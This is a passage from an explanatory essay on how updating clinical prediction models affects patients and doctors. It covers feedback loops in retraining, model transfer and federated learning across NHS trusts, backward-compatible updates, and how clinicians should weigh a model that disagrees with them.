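Suppose a certain pattern of glucose readings leads to a high-risk week 40% of the time. A first model learns this from records made before anyone used it. The clinic phones every family whose predicted risk is above 20%, and adjusting the insulin prevents three-quarters of the high-risk weeks, so only 10% of these patients now have one. A second version, trained on the new records, predicts a 10% risk for them. The clinic therefore doesn't phone, and the rate returns to 40%. A third version, trained on those records, predicts 40%, and the calls start again. For every 1,000 such patient-weeks, the second version's error leads to 300 more high-risk weeks, even though its prediction matched its training records.

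The pneumonia model made a similar error about asthma because doctors' usual treatment had lowered the recorded risk. In the diabetes example, the model's predictions prompted the treatment, so replacing the model also removes the treatment.

Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) analyse repeated retraining of this kind in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*. Let ρ be a patient's score and h(ρ) the rate of bad outcomes after staff have responded to that score. If each new version fits the latest records perfectly, its score is h of the previous score. Higher scores bring more care, which reduces bad outcomes, so h falls as ρ rises. If h falls steeply enough around the point where h(ρ) = ρ, the scores end up alternating between two values. The formula for one of their hypothetical patients gives successive scores of 50%, 4%, 43% and 6%.

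If staff respond more gradually, the scores can settle. Suppose a score of 40% prompts enough care to prevent 40% of bad weeks, a score of 24% prompts enough to prevent 24%, and so on. The successive scores are then 40%, 24%, 30% and 28%, approaching 29%. At that point the model is accurate, because 29% of patients who receive the care prompted by a score of 29% have a bad week. But a doctor could easily mistake 29% for the patient's risk without extra care, which is still 40%. Liley and colleagues also show that using the settled scores to allocate limited care may not get it to the patients who would benefit most.

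Real swings are probably smaller than in these examples, since staff do not respond to every alert and developers often keep older records. But a simulation of intensive care suggests that even one retraining can make a model worse. HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting* reports that a model that predicts death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining, with its sensitivity held at 90%, so it raised more false alarms to catch the same share of deaths. The model also lost 8% to 15% of its specificity when the researchers trained it after a kidney-injury model had come into use.

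Alerts can also make a prediction come true. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of a high predicted risk of death that leads doctors to withdraw life-sustaining treatment. The patient dies, and the next version of the model learns from the death as if it confirmed the prediction.

Nobody acted on the predictions in the diabetes study, so its flip rates do not include these effects. A clinic that did act on them could measure the effects by withholding the score for a random group of patients, one of the remedies that Liley and colleagues discuss. In the example above, 100 such patient-weeks would still show a risk of about 40%, but a phone call could have prevented around 30 of the bad weeks. Clinics could also record when a prediction changed a clinician's decision, without withholding scores. The intensive care researchers recommend this, according to ACP Internist's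 *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). Developers would then know which outcomes an alert might have altered, though they would still have to estimate what would have happened without it.

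## COVID-19 screening at four NHS trusts: one shared model or local versions

The diabetes team retrained a model to keep it up to date. A hospital may also retrain another hospital's model to suit its own patients. In *Machine learning generalizability across healthcare settings*, Yang, Soltan and Clifton (2022) compared such retraining with two simpler ways of adopting a model. They used records from four NHS trusts (organisations that run hospitals in England's National Health Service) in Oxford, Portsmouth, Birmingham and Bedfordshire.

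The model estimated whether a patient arriving at an emergency department had COVID-19, using routine blood tests and vital signs such as temperature and breathing rate. The researchers trained a separate small neural network on each trust's records, then tested each one at the other three trusts.

### Three ways to adopt another hospital's model

The network gives each patient a score between 0 and 1, and a threshold turns the score into a yes or no. Yang and colleagues set the threshold so that each network would catch 85% of cases at the trust where they had developed it. A trust that borrows the network has three options:

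- *Use it as it is.* The trust keeps both the parameters and the threshold.
- *Reset the threshold.* The trust keeps the parameters but finds the threshold that catches 85% of cases in its own records.
- *Retrain it.* The trust continues the training on its own records, which changes the parameters, and then sets a new threshold. The team used only half of each trust's training records for this, to imitate a hospital with little data. They also kept each change to the parameters small, so that the network would not lose what it had learned elsewhere.

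The table gives the average result for the three borrowed networks at each trust and, for comparison, the AUC of a network the team trained from scratch on that trust's own records.

| Trust | AUC, as it is or new threshold | AUC, retrained | AUC, own network | Cases caught, as it is | Cases caught, new threshold | Cases caught, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 0.866 | 0.873 | 0.878 | 76% | 80% | 81% |
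| Portsmouth | 0.869 | 0.889 | 0.902 | 67% | 79% | 80% |
| Birmingham | 0.860 | 0.870 | 0.893 | 71% | 88% | 86% |
| Bedfordshire | 0.915 | 0.925 | 0.902 | 86% | 86% | 86% |

Changing the threshold accounted for most of the improvement in the number of cases caught, although it leaves the ranking of patients, and so the AUC, unchanged. Portsmouth's test records included 384 patients with COVID-19. On average, a borrowed network would have missed about 126 of them without changes, 80 with a new threshold and 76 after retraining. A lower threshold also produces more false alarms. Retraining did improve the ranking, but it raised the AUC by only 0.01 to 0.02. Bedfordshire's figures provide little evidence either way, because only 29 of its test patients had COVID-19.

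Retraining helped least at Oxford, the only trust where the test patients came from a later wave of the pandemic than the training records. Some of the benefit of local retraining may therefore fade as patients change.

With every approach, at least 95.9% of the patients the model cleared did not have COVID-19. A high figure is easy to reach when few patients have the disease. Only 4.4% of Birmingham's test patients had it, so a model that cleared everyone there would have been right 95.6% of the time.

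### What a doctor at two trusts would see

Suppose Oxford and Portsmouth both borrow Birmingham's network, and a doctor who works at both enters the same patient's findings at each. If the trusts have only reset the threshold, the score might be 0.40 at both, with a threshold of 0.35 at Oxford and 0.45 at Portsmouth. The patient then tests positive at Oxford and negative at Portsmouth. The doctor can see why if the software displays the score and the threshold.

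If the trusts have each retrained the network, the same patient might score 0.40 at Oxford and 0.55 at Portsmouth, and the doctor cannot tell which findings account for the gap. What she has learned about one version's mistakes may not apply to the other, as with the second Epic sepsis model. Yang and colleagues measured how much retraining improved accuracy but not how often two versions would disagree about the same patient.

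Networks developed elsewhere and used without changes performed inconsistently across trusts, catching 76% of cases at Oxford and 67% at Portsmouth. Yang and colleagues point out that even when the AUC is similar at every site, the balance between missed cases and false alarms can vary, which makes a model hard for clinicians to trust.

Even an unaltered network can give the same patient different scores at different trusts. Before a blood result enters the network, software rescales it by subtracting an average and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely results vary. This study used averages from each trust's own test records, because a hospital that borrows a model often cannot get the original ones. If a patient's C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, is 60 mg/L, the network receives 0.5 at a trust with an average of 40 and a standard deviation of 40. At a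 trust with an average of 70 and a standard deviation of 50, it receives −0.2. The doctor has entered the same result, but the network treats it as above average at one trust and slightly below average at the other.

### Training one model at several hospitals

Hatherley and Sparrow suggest that makers could sometimes eliminate variation between sites through federated learning, in which hospitals train one model together without sharing their patients' records. Hatherley, Søgaard and colleagues (2025), in *Federated learning, ethics, and the double black box problem in medical AI*, describe how a typical round works:

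1. A central server selects the hospitals that will take part and sends them the current model.
2. Each hospital trains its copy on its own patients and sends the changed parameters back. The records stay at the hospital.
3. The server combines the parameters into one model and sends it to all the hospitals, and the next round begins.

The most common way to combine them is an average that gives more weight to hospitals with more data:

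w = (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + …) / (n₁ + n₂ + …)

Here w₁ is the value of a parameter after training at the first hospital, and n₁ is the number of training patients there. If training produces a value of 0.50 at a hospital with 8,000 patients and 0.20 at one with 2,000, both hospitals receive 0.44. The model can keep changing from round to round, but at any one time every hospital has the same parameters.

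Soltan, Thakur and colleagues (2024), in *A scalable federated learning solution for secondary care using low-cost microcomputing*, tried this at the same four trusts. They supplied each trust with a Raspberry Pi, a very small computer that costs £45 to £85. Oxford, Portsmouth and Birmingham trained a network together over 150 rounds, using records from 130,941 patients. The team then tested it on patients from the second wave of the pandemic:

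| Trust | AUC | Cases caught | Share of positive results that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 0.872 | 81% | 30% |
| Portsmouth | 0.876 | 77% | 36% |
| Bedfordshire (not used in training) | 0.917 | 90% | 35% |

A doctor who moved between these trusts could have relied on a positive result about equally at each. An extra round of local training raised the AUC by only 0.001 at Oxford and 0.007 at Portsmouth. Separate local versions would have given doctors at these trusts inconsistent scores for almost no gain in accuracy. Soltan and colleagues warn that local training may matter more where hospitals measure the model's inputs differently.

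Soltan and colleagues also report that the shared network did far better than local ones, which had AUCs of only 0.574 at Oxford and 0.622 at Portsmouth. This comparison probably overstates the benefit of federated learning, because the local networks seem to have had a single round of training, compared with 150 for the shared one. Yang and colleagues' network, trained on Oxford's records alone with similar inputs, reached 0.878. A fairer conclusion is that the shared network roughly matched a well-trained local one.

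Yang and colleagues also trained a shared network on the pooled records of all four trusts. It did worse than the borrowed networks at three trusts and about the same at Birmingham. Rescaling may partly explain this, because the team rescaled the training records together but the test records separately for each trust.

### When hospitals still get different answers

In Soltan and colleagues' study, the same patient could test positive at one trust and negative at another even if both used identical model parameters. Oxford and Portsmouth each set their own threshold, and each trust filled in missing blood results with the median from its own training records. Hatherley and Sparrow anticipated that if hospitals have to process their data before the model can use it, the extra local software can bring variation back.

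The method described above, horizontal federated learning, requires hospitals to record the same kinds of information. Two other kinds of federated learning produce a different model for each participant. Vertical federated learning combines different information about the same people, for instance from a hospital and a health insurer. Federated transfer learning is used when both the patients and the information differ.

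Hatherley and Sparrow expect that many other hospitals may be unable to take part because the computing equipment and standardised records would be too expensive. The Raspberry Pi result suggests that equipment for a small model can be inexpensive, but a network that reads scans would need far more computing power. Soltan and colleagues also had to tell the trusts in advance how to format their data and restart the process when connections dropped.

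Sharing one model is harder still with implanted devices. An implant that learns to predict one patient's epileptic seizures would have to transmit what it had learned and accept changes based on other patients, which would put privacy at risk and give hackers a way in. Hatherley and Sparrow conclude that the choice in such cases is between accepting variation and not using adaptive models. Variation may be the main reason to want an adaptive implant, because the device can adjust to one person's body.

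### Whom a common model serves

Even where a common model is possible, it may not be best for patients. Futoma, Simons and colleagues (2020), in *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning*, argue that demanding models that work everywhere often produces ones that are mediocre everywhere. They imagine a large specialist hospital with a model that predicts which patients will catch a contagious bowel infection. The model works well there but fails at a rural partner hospital, because only the first hospital has a policy of restricting antibiotics. They think the first hospital should keep using the model, since its failure elsewhere doesn't harm the patients it helps. But staff need to know that the model depends on the policy, so that they update the model if the policy changes. Futoma and colleagues make an exception for research into how a disease works, where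 local habits should not affect the result.

Hatherley and Sparrow see a conflict between two kinds of unfairness. A shared model may suit the largest group of patients and serve others worse. In the averaging example above, a value of 0.20 suited the small hospital's patients, but the hospital received 0.44. Local models can fit such a hospital better, and may therefore help minorities who are poorly represented in national data. But some local models may develop worse biases than others or stop improving, and the quality of a patient's care then depends on which hospital is nearby. Developers can give more weight to the hospitals where a shared model does worst, but Hatherley and colleagues warn that this may make the model less accurate at the others.

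The four trusts could have been a good test of this conflict. In the federated study, 14.5% of Birmingham's pre-pandemic patients were South Asian, compared with 0.5% at Portsmouth. Birmingham also supplied the fewest COVID-19 cases for training, 439 of 1,772. But the second-wave evaluation did not include Birmingham, so the study's main results do not measure how well the shared model worked at the trust where it was most likely to fit badly.

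### Which hospitals gain from sharing

More recent studies suggest that small hospitals gain most from federated learning. Jackson, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Learning Performance Depends on Site Variation in Global HIV Data Consortia*, predicted death, tuberculosis and certain cancers in 22,234 people with HIV at six sites in Latin America and the Caribbean. The best federated method had average AUCs 0.008 to 0.019 higher than local models. Two Honduran sites with 382 and 283 patients gained much more than the site in Haiti, which had 13,456 patients and gained almost nothing. Haiti's epidemic also differs from those in the other countries, so their records may have added little. In simulations where patients differed greatly between sites, local models did better than federated ones.

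The best method in that study ended with local training, so each site had its own version of the model. The sites gained accuracy, but a doctor who moved between them could still see different outputs for the same patient.

In *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*, Burkhart, Solo and colleagues (2026) studied 122,251 intensive care stays at three American health systems and found that local models became competitive after about 3,000 training examples. Pooling all the records raised the average AUC only from 0.810 to 0.816. They suggest that a hospital with little data should start with a shared model and rely more on local training as its records accumulate. Doctors there would then have to adjust to a model that changes over time and grows less like the versions at other hospitals.

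The figure of 3,000 is not a general rule. *Improving the performance of machine learning algorithms for health outcomes predictions* compared eight ways of choosing training data for models that predicted death from COVID-19 at 18 Brazilian hospitals. Training only on the hospital's own records worked best at 11 of them, although the 18 hospitals had just 8,477 patients in total. By contrast, *Simulating Federated Learning to Enable Multi‐Hospital Collaboration for Lumbopelvic Alignment Estimation* reports that at a hospital with few spinal images, a local model had an average error of 16.5° in measuring one angle, compared with 6.9° for a federated model.

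Differences in record-keeping can make a shared model worse than local ones. Sheikhalishahi, Kaspar and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Silo Federated Learning for Predicting Successful Mechanical Ventilation Weaning*, used five intensive care databases to predict whether doctors could safely reduce a patient's ventilator support. Local models did best within their own institutions, with AUCs from 0.68 to 0.84, while the federated model averaged 0.74. The team had converted all the records to a common format, but this could not supply measurements that staff had never entered, and the share of missing heart-rate values still ranged from 24% to 92%.

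A shared model can also rank patients better while giving less accurate risk estimates. In *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026), federated training across 33 sites improved ranking, measured by AUC, at many of them, but generally worsened the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the actual outcome.

Small hospitals could instead train a simpler model themselves. Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, compared intensive care models in Dresden and Boston. Simpler models, including additive ones like Caruana's pneumonia model, needed much less local data than complex ones and lost less accuracy when moved between hospitals. Doctors can also read an additive model, so if two hospitals' versions make different predictions for the same patient, doctors can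 find the curve that differs.

### Training data that nobody sees in full

Federated learning protects patients' records by keeping them at each hospital, but this also stops anyone from inspecting all the data behind the model. Hatherley and colleagues call this federation opacity, and they call its combination with the opacity of the model's outputs a double black box. For example, a first-year trainee might label the scans at one hospital while a group of experienced doctors agrees on the labels at another. Developers with all the scans could compare the labels and correct the poor ones. In a federation they see only the parameters that each hospital sends, so they may not notice the poor labels or be able to trace a later error to its source.

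In Soltan and colleagues' study, only parameters and summary results left the trusts, so the team had to decide in advance which groups of patients to analyse separately and could not easily follow up an unexpected result. These limits were mild because several of the researchers had already examined the four trusts' raw data for an earlier study. A federation of hospitals whose records the developers had never seen would be harder to check.

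People can still read a simple model despite federation opacity. Soltan and colleagues also trained a federated logistic regression and could list the weight it gave to each finding. If a federated pneumonia model learned that asthma lowers the risk of death, a doctor could still see the suspicious weight. The developers would need the hospitals' help to find out which hospitals' records had produced it and how those hospitals treated asthma patients.

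Federation opacity affects doctors on a ward even though they rarely see a model's training data. They depend on developers and auditors to find faults that can't be detected from a single output, and federation opacity makes that work harder. A hospital can still test whether the shared model works on its own patients, but if it doesn't, the cause may lie in records that only another hospital can open.

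## Experiments in which the AI is updated under its users

Doctors who use a model gradually learn where it goes wrong, whether their hospital shares it with others or trains its own. Researchers call the line between the cases a system gets right and those it gets wrong its error boundary. A user's mental model includes a guess about where that boundary is. In interviews for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, radiologists said they learned a chest X-ray tool's typical mistakes, rechecked the kinds of findings it often got wrong, and moved faster through the rest.

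An update can change which cases an AI gets wrong without anyone telling the users. Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* (2019) gives the example of a doctor who finds a diagnostic model most helpful with her older patients. An update raises the model's overall accuracy from 95% to 98% but introduces errors for older patients, so she now trusts it in the cases where it has become worse. The main experiments on this problem used a computer game, and the players were not clinicians.

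### A game about when to trust a machine

For *Beyond Accuracy* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues hired players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Players judged whether objects on an imaginary assembly line were defective. For each object, an AI called Marvin recommended an answer, and the player could either accept it or press a "compute" button that always gave the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents.

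The researchers assigned the true answers at random, so nobody could learn to judge the objects. Players could learn only which objects Marvin got wrong, because Marvin's errors followed a hidden rule such as "wrong about every small circle". If Marvin is right 80% of the time, a player who always accepts earns nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0), and so does one who always computes. A player who knows the rule earns an average of 3.2 cents per object.

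Players learned the rule mostly by losing money. After accepting a wrong answer from Marvin about a small red circle, one player began to override it on small red circles. She kept accepting its answers about small blue circles until she lost money on those too. After one more mistake with a red circle, she worked out that colour didn't matter and made the best choice every time after that.

Players did worse when the rule had two separate parts or when the objects had more visible features. They found random errors harder still. When Marvin failed on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and on no others, players kept improving. When it also failed on 15% of the other objects, only about half the players chose correctly, and players hardly improved with practice.

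Medical models probably resemble the last version of the game more than the first, because their mistakes seldom follow a simple rule and the doctor and the model often have different information. Bansal and colleagues point out that a doctor may know a patient isn't taking his medication when the electronic record doesn't show it. The study may also make learning look easier than it was. To remove people who weren't trying, the team excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of players, some of whom may have tried and failed.

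### Changing the AI halfway through

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) used the same game to test updates. Players inspected 150 objects, and after the 75th the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. For some players the update was compatible, meaning it added no new errors. For example, if Marvin had been wrong about blue squares, it might now be wrong only about small blue squares. For others it was incompatible, and Marvin began to fail on objects it used to get right. For a third group, Marvin became more accurate but kept its old error boundary.

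Players did better after a compatible update than they would have done with the old Marvin, but worse after an incompatible one, even though the new Marvin was more accurate. After the incompatible update, their scores dropped and then levelled off as they learned the new rule. Hatherley argues that in medicine this relearning period could put patients at substantial risk, even if doctors eventually do as well as before.

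The result depends on the payoffs. For a player who knew the rule perfectly, the update was worth only 0.2 cents per object, or 15 cents over the remaining 75. Accepting one new error cost 16 cents. Bansal and colleagues set the penalty high to imitate high-stakes decisions, and a missed heart attack is much worse than an unnecessary blood test. But where mistakes do little harm and are easy to correct, a more accurate model could be worth having even if it confuses its users for a while.

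Players also found out after every object whether they had been right. A doctor may wait days to learn a patient's diagnosis, or never learn it, so she could take much longer to notice that the updated AI makes errors in different cases.

### Counting the new errors

Bansal and colleagues measure how far an update preserves what users have learned with a compatibility score:

compatibility = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version got right)

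A score of 1 means that the update added no errors. Suppose a hospital runs both versions on the same 100 cases:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Old version wrong | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Total | 88 | 12 | 100 |

Accuracy rises from 80% to 88%, and compatibility is 72/80, or 0.90. The new version makes only 12 errors, but eight of them are in cases where users had learned to trust the system. (The flip rate would be 24%, because it also counts the 16 corrections.)

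Under the game's payoffs, a player who had learned the old error boundary perfectly would have earned 320 cents on these 100 cases before the update. If she keeps accepting the same 80 answers after the update, she earns 72 × 4 − 8 × 16 = 160 cents, which is 160 cents less. Once she has learned the new boundary, she can earn 352 cents. That is 32 cents more per 100 cases than before the update, so she needs another 500 cases to make up what she lost by playing 100 cases with her old habits. If the maker updates the model again before then, she may never earn more in total than she would have without the updates.

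### A penalty for new errors

Developers train a model to reduce its loss, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct answer. The usual loss takes no account of the previous version, so retraining has no reason to protect the cases that version got right. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty:

new loss = L + λ × D

L is the usual loss, D is the same loss counted only on cases the old version got right, and λ is the weight given to D. With λ = 1, those cases count double. For example, if the new version gives a 20% risk of death to a patient who died, the usual loss is −ln(0.2), or 1.61. If the old version had correctly predicted the death, the loss becomes 3.22, so training corrects that mistake more strongly.

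The team tried this on records used to predict reoffending, unpaid loans and death in hospital. At first, raising the penalty made the new version more compatible with little loss of accuracy. Beyond roughly the middle of the range, further gains in compatibility reduced accuracy noticeably more. Training the new version to copy the old one's probabilities worked less well, because the old version was less accurate and its probabilities were unreliable.

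A developer still has to choose λ, and a sensible choice depends on how long users take to relearn the system and how much harm they do in the meantime. Bansal and colleagues consider retraining the users instead, but doubt experts would have time after every update. Developers also often can't summarise the changes in a way people can understand.

The compatibility score counts every case the old version got right, including cases where a particular user never trusted it. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) therefore fits the penalty to individual users to improve the trade-off between accuracy and compatibility. In one of its tests, the gain ranged from about 4% for some groups of users to 61% for another. In a hospital, this could give two doctors on the same ward different versions of a model, and so different outputs for the same patient.

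### Compatibility for risk rankings

In Bansal and colleagues' tests of models that predict hospital deaths, compatibility was sometimes very low. They trained a logistic regression on 200 patients and then a new one on 5,000. The AUC rose from 0.68 to 0.77, but compatibility was only 0.40, which means the new version misclassified 60% of the patients the old one had classified correctly. At that score, overall accuracy can rise only if the old version was right for fewer than 62.5% of patients. The new version's higher AUC shows that it ranked patients by risk more accurately, so part of the problem may have been the cutoff that turned each risk into a yes or no.

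*Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility* (Ötles, Denton and Wiens, 2023) gives an example in which two versions of a model both rank every patient perfectly, yet the compatibility score is 0.5, 0.75 or 1 depending on the cutoff chosen for the new version. Many clinical models have no fixed cutoff. A doctor, for example, may admit lower-risk patients on a quiet day than when the emergency department is full.

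Their alternative, rank-based compatibility, uses pairs of patients in which one had the outcome and the other did not. A version of the model ranks a pair correctly if it gives the higher risk to the patient who had the outcome, and the AUC is the share of all pairs ranked correctly. Rank-based compatibility is the share of the old version's correct pairs that the new version also ranks correctly. In one example, five patients with one outcome and six with the other form 30 pairs. The old version ranks 26 correctly and the new one 28, but the new one gets one of the original 26 wrong, so its rank-based compatibility is 25/26, or 0.96.

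Ötles and colleagues tested the measure on 8,577 intensive care patients, using data from the first 48 hours to predict death in hospital. They used 1,000 patients to develop the old version of the model and 5,000 to develop the new one, kept the rest for testing, and repeated the process 40 times. Like Bansal and colleagues, they added a penalty during training, but theirs applied to pairs of patients that the old version ranked correctly and the new one did not.

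| | Ordinary updates | Updates with the penalty | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-based compatibility | 0.947 | 0.966 | +0.019 (0.005 to 0.035) |
| AUC | about 0.837 | 0.828 | −0.009 (−0.030 to 0.011) |

These results are for one setting of the penalty. The team tried 121 settings, and 57 of them improved compatibility without a statistically significant loss of AUC.

A score of 0.947 is less impressive than it sounds because two fairly accurate versions cannot score very low. If their AUCs are 0.80 and 0.83, the lowest possible score is (0.80 + 0.83 − 1)/0.80, or 0.79. The gain of 0.019, though small, removes about a third of the new ranking errors.

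But the penalty may have made the new version worse at ranking pairs overall. Suppose the old version ranked 800 of every 1,000 pairs correctly. The penalty would then reduce the new errors from about 42 to 27. If it really lowered the AUC by 0.009, though, the new version would rank nine fewer pairs correctly than it would without the penalty, so it must also correct about 24 fewer of the old version's mistakes. The fall in AUC could be due to chance, but the study was too small to rule out a loss of up to 0.03.

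Like the AUC, rank-based compatibility ignores the size of the predicted risks. If an update halved every patient's predicted risk, the score would be a perfect 1, but a doctor who had learned to order more tests at a predicted risk of 30% would order too few. Ötles and colleagues recommend the original compatibility score for alerts with a fixed cutoff, such as sepsis alarms, and the rank-based score for ranking patients. They did not test either score with users, and they don't yet know what counts as a good value.

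### New reasons for the same answers

An update can also change a model's explanations while its answers stay the same. Wang and Yin (2023), in *Watch Out for Updates*, tested this with Mechanical Turk workers. In one experiment, 361 people judged whether mushrooms were poisonous, a subject most of them knew little about. In two others, 394 and 412 people predicted whether borrowers would repay a loan, a task where they could use common sense.

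All the participants in an experiment first completed 15 tasks with the same model, which showed its answer and the two features that had influenced it most. The researchers then announced an update. In the next 15 tasks, the model gave everyone the same answers, but some participants saw the same kind of explanation as before, while others saw explanations that were partly or almost entirely different. Nobody learned whether the answers were right.

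The new explanations had no reliable effect on how often people's decisions matched the model's answer. But in the loan tasks, people became more satisfied with the model when its explanations changed from irrelevant features, such as the month of the loan, to sensible ones, such as income, and less satisfied when the change went the other way. Reported trust moved in the same directions, most clearly among people who had understood the old model well.

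Doctors know a lot about their subject, so the loan tasks are probably the better comparison. An update that makes a model's reasons more medically plausible without improving its answers might make doctors more confident in it. The experiments do not show that they would follow it more often.

People who noticed a bigger change in the explanations also tended to think the model had become more accurate. Wang and Yin suspect that people expect updates to be improvements, as with new versions of most products. Participants also struggled to form an accurate mental model of the AI. The first 15 tasks repeated three simple patterns, yet fewer than three in ten participants could answer all three questions about them afterwards.

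### Helping users notice a bad update

Showing users where two versions differ may work better than telling them that the model has changed. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (*Assessing Policy Updates*, 2025) asked people to correct a software agent as it moved around a grid, collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava. After each of five rounds, a program used the corrections to select a new version, which could be better or worse. One group only received a notice of the update, and their agent switched automatically. The others watched the old and new versions side by side and then decided whether to adopt the new one. They saw this comparison either on the same grid, on a random one, or on the grid where the two versions' scores differed most.

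People who saw the grid with the biggest difference were significantly better at judging whether the update had helped, especially when it had made the agent worse. The researchers had warned participants that updates could do harm, but many still tended to assume that their corrections had improved the agent.

A hospital could similarly show doctors a few past patients on whom the two versions disagreed most, and what happened to them. That would be harder than in the game, where the researchers could calculate exactly how well each version did. A few striking cases could also give doctors a false impression of how the new version usually behaves.

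### Whether clinicians would react the same way

As of 2026, there appears to be no published experiment in which researchers updated an AI while clinicians were using it. The claim that updates disrupt doctors' mental models therefore rests on interviews, game experiments with non-clinicians, and the reasonable assumption that doctors learn from experience in a similar way to the players in those games.

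Doctors might cope better than Marvin's players, who had no knowledge of their own to check its answers against. A doctor may recognise that a new output makes no medical sense. But in the experiments by Jabbour, Qazi and their colleagues, clinicians missed many wrong outputs even from systems that stayed the same. Researchers could adapt those experiments quite easily to study updates, by giving clinicians a series of written cases and switching the model halfway through for a random half of the clinicians.

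### What a compatible update can still get wrong

An update can be fully compatible with the old model and still require doctors to change their habits. An update that corrects a model's fault with kidney patients, as in the earlier chest pain example, may score a perfect 1 because it adds no errors. But the score does not reflect that doctors who had learned to discount the model's outputs for those patients need to hear about the correction so that they can stop doing so.

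The penalty can also work against a correction that patients need. The old pneumonia models predicted low risk for people with asthma, and the compatibility score would count most of those predictions as correct, because most of these patients survived under intensive treatment. A safer version that rated them as high risk would be scored as adding many new errors, and the penalty would push training back towards the dangerous pattern. Developers who use the penalty therefore need to check that the old version's "correct" predictions are also a safe guide to treatment.

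An update with a high compatibility score can also introduce serious new errors, because the score counts every case equally. Suppose a sepsis alarm is tested on 1,000 patients, 20 of whom have sepsis. The old version is right about 950 patients, including 16 of those with sepsis. The new version avoids 30 of the old version's false alarms but misses eight of the 16 sepsis cases that the old one caught. Accuracy rises from 95% to 97.2%, and the compatibility score is 942/950, or 0.99, but the number of missed sepsis cases rises from four to 12.

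A hospital could catch this by calculating compatibility separately for patients who have the disease, which would give a score of only 8/16, or 0.50. It could do the same for older patients or any other group for whom doctors have come to rely on the model.

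## A doctor given two answers for the same findings

A compatibility score measures how many of the old version's correct answers remain correct after an update, but a doctor still has to decide which answer to believe about an individual patient. In a thought experiment, Hatherley describes a doctor who enters three findings, a, b and c, into a diagnostic system and gets diagnosis x. She accepts it and treats the patient for x. After an update, she sees a second patient whose symptoms and history match the first patient's in every relevant way. She enters a, b and c again, and the system gives diagnosis y.

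This update changes the diagnosis from x to y, whereas the one in the earlier chest pain example changed the size of a risk. There may be no treatment halfway between those for x and y. The new answer also casts doubt on the first patient's diagnosis, because that patient may have had y all along.

### Why the newer answer may be wrong

Update opacity, as Hatherley defines it, occurs when experts who inspect a model cannot say why its current version gives a different output from a previous version for the same input. He treats it as a kind of inference opacity, the ordinary difficulty of seeing why a model gives a particular output, but it concerns the difference between versions rather than one version at one time. Update opacity causes the most trouble for experienced users who had come to trust the old version. A doctor who joins the hospital after the update has only the ordinary difficulty,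 because she never learned what to expect from the old version.

The doctor might assume that y is right because it comes from the latest version, and Hatherley thinks mentally exhausted users are more likely to defer to the newer output. The assumption has some basis, since makers usually release updates to improve accuracy. But Hatherley cites research in which adding training data sometimes made a model less accurate overall, or less accurate for the group it served worst.

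Even a real improvement is weaker evidence about one patient than it seems. In the earlier example of 100 cases, the old version was right about 80 and the new one about 88. If each case has only two possible answers, the versions disagreed about 24 cases, and the new version was right in 16 of them. A doctor who knows only that the versions disagree should give the new one a two-in-three chance of being right, not 88%. With more than two possible diagnoses, both versions could be wrong when they disagree. The old version may also have been more accurate for patients like this one.

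### How far to revise a judgement

Even without an update, a doctor has to decide how far to change her mind when an opaque system disagrees with her. Hatherley, drawing on the philosopher Maya Krishnan, calls this the reconciliation problem. *On the Ethics of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Healthcare* (Grote and Berens, 2020) discusses a dermatologist and an algorithm that classify a skin lesion differently with about equal confidence. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) quotes Grote and Berens's view that deferring to the algorithm would seem reasonable, because it probably learned from the opinions of several experts. But they also think the dermatologist can hardly tell how much weight to give the algorithm without knowing how it produces its results.

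Philosophers have discussed a similar problem, called peer disagreement, in which two people with the same evidence and comparable expertise reach different conclusions. For example, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic might work out each person's share of a restaurant bill, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Some philosophers think both friends should become less confident, and others think the one who calculated correctly may keep her confidence, but in either case the friends can go through the sum together.

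A doctor cannot do that with an opaque model. Her evidence also differs from the model's, because she can see how ill the patient looks and hear what worries him. Pozzi and colleagues add that the usual criteria for being a peer, such as intelligence and freedom from bias, hardly apply to software. They cite Krishnan's point that the standard debate leaves out disagreements between such different parties.

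The doctor can still treat the model's output as evidence if she knows how accurate the model is. Suppose a question has a yes-or-no answer, the doctor is right 80% of the time, the model is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They disagree only when exactly one of them is right, so the chance that it is the model is:

(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.69

The doctor should lean towards the model, although it will be wrong in nearly a third of their disagreements. If the model's accuracy were also 80%, they would be equally likely to be right, as peers are. If it were 70%, the model's chance of being right when they disagree would be 0.37, and she should usually keep her own diagnosis. Her best response therefore depends on the model's accuracy for patients like this one, and an update can change that accuracy without her knowing.

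*Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* suggests another way to combine the two opinions, by adding the probabilities that the doctor and the model give each diagnosis and rescaling the totals to 100%. If the doctor gives pneumonia 70% and heart failure 30%, and the model gives them 40% and 60%, the combined figures are 55% and 45%. If an updated model gives 20% and 80%, the combined figures become 45% and 55%. Heart failure is now the leading diagnosis, although neither the findings nor the doctor's opinion has changed. This method also gives the doctor and the model equal weight, which is reasonable only if they are about equally reliable.

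### Rules for settling a disagreement

Some writers have proposed general rules instead. Pozzi and colleagues describe three:

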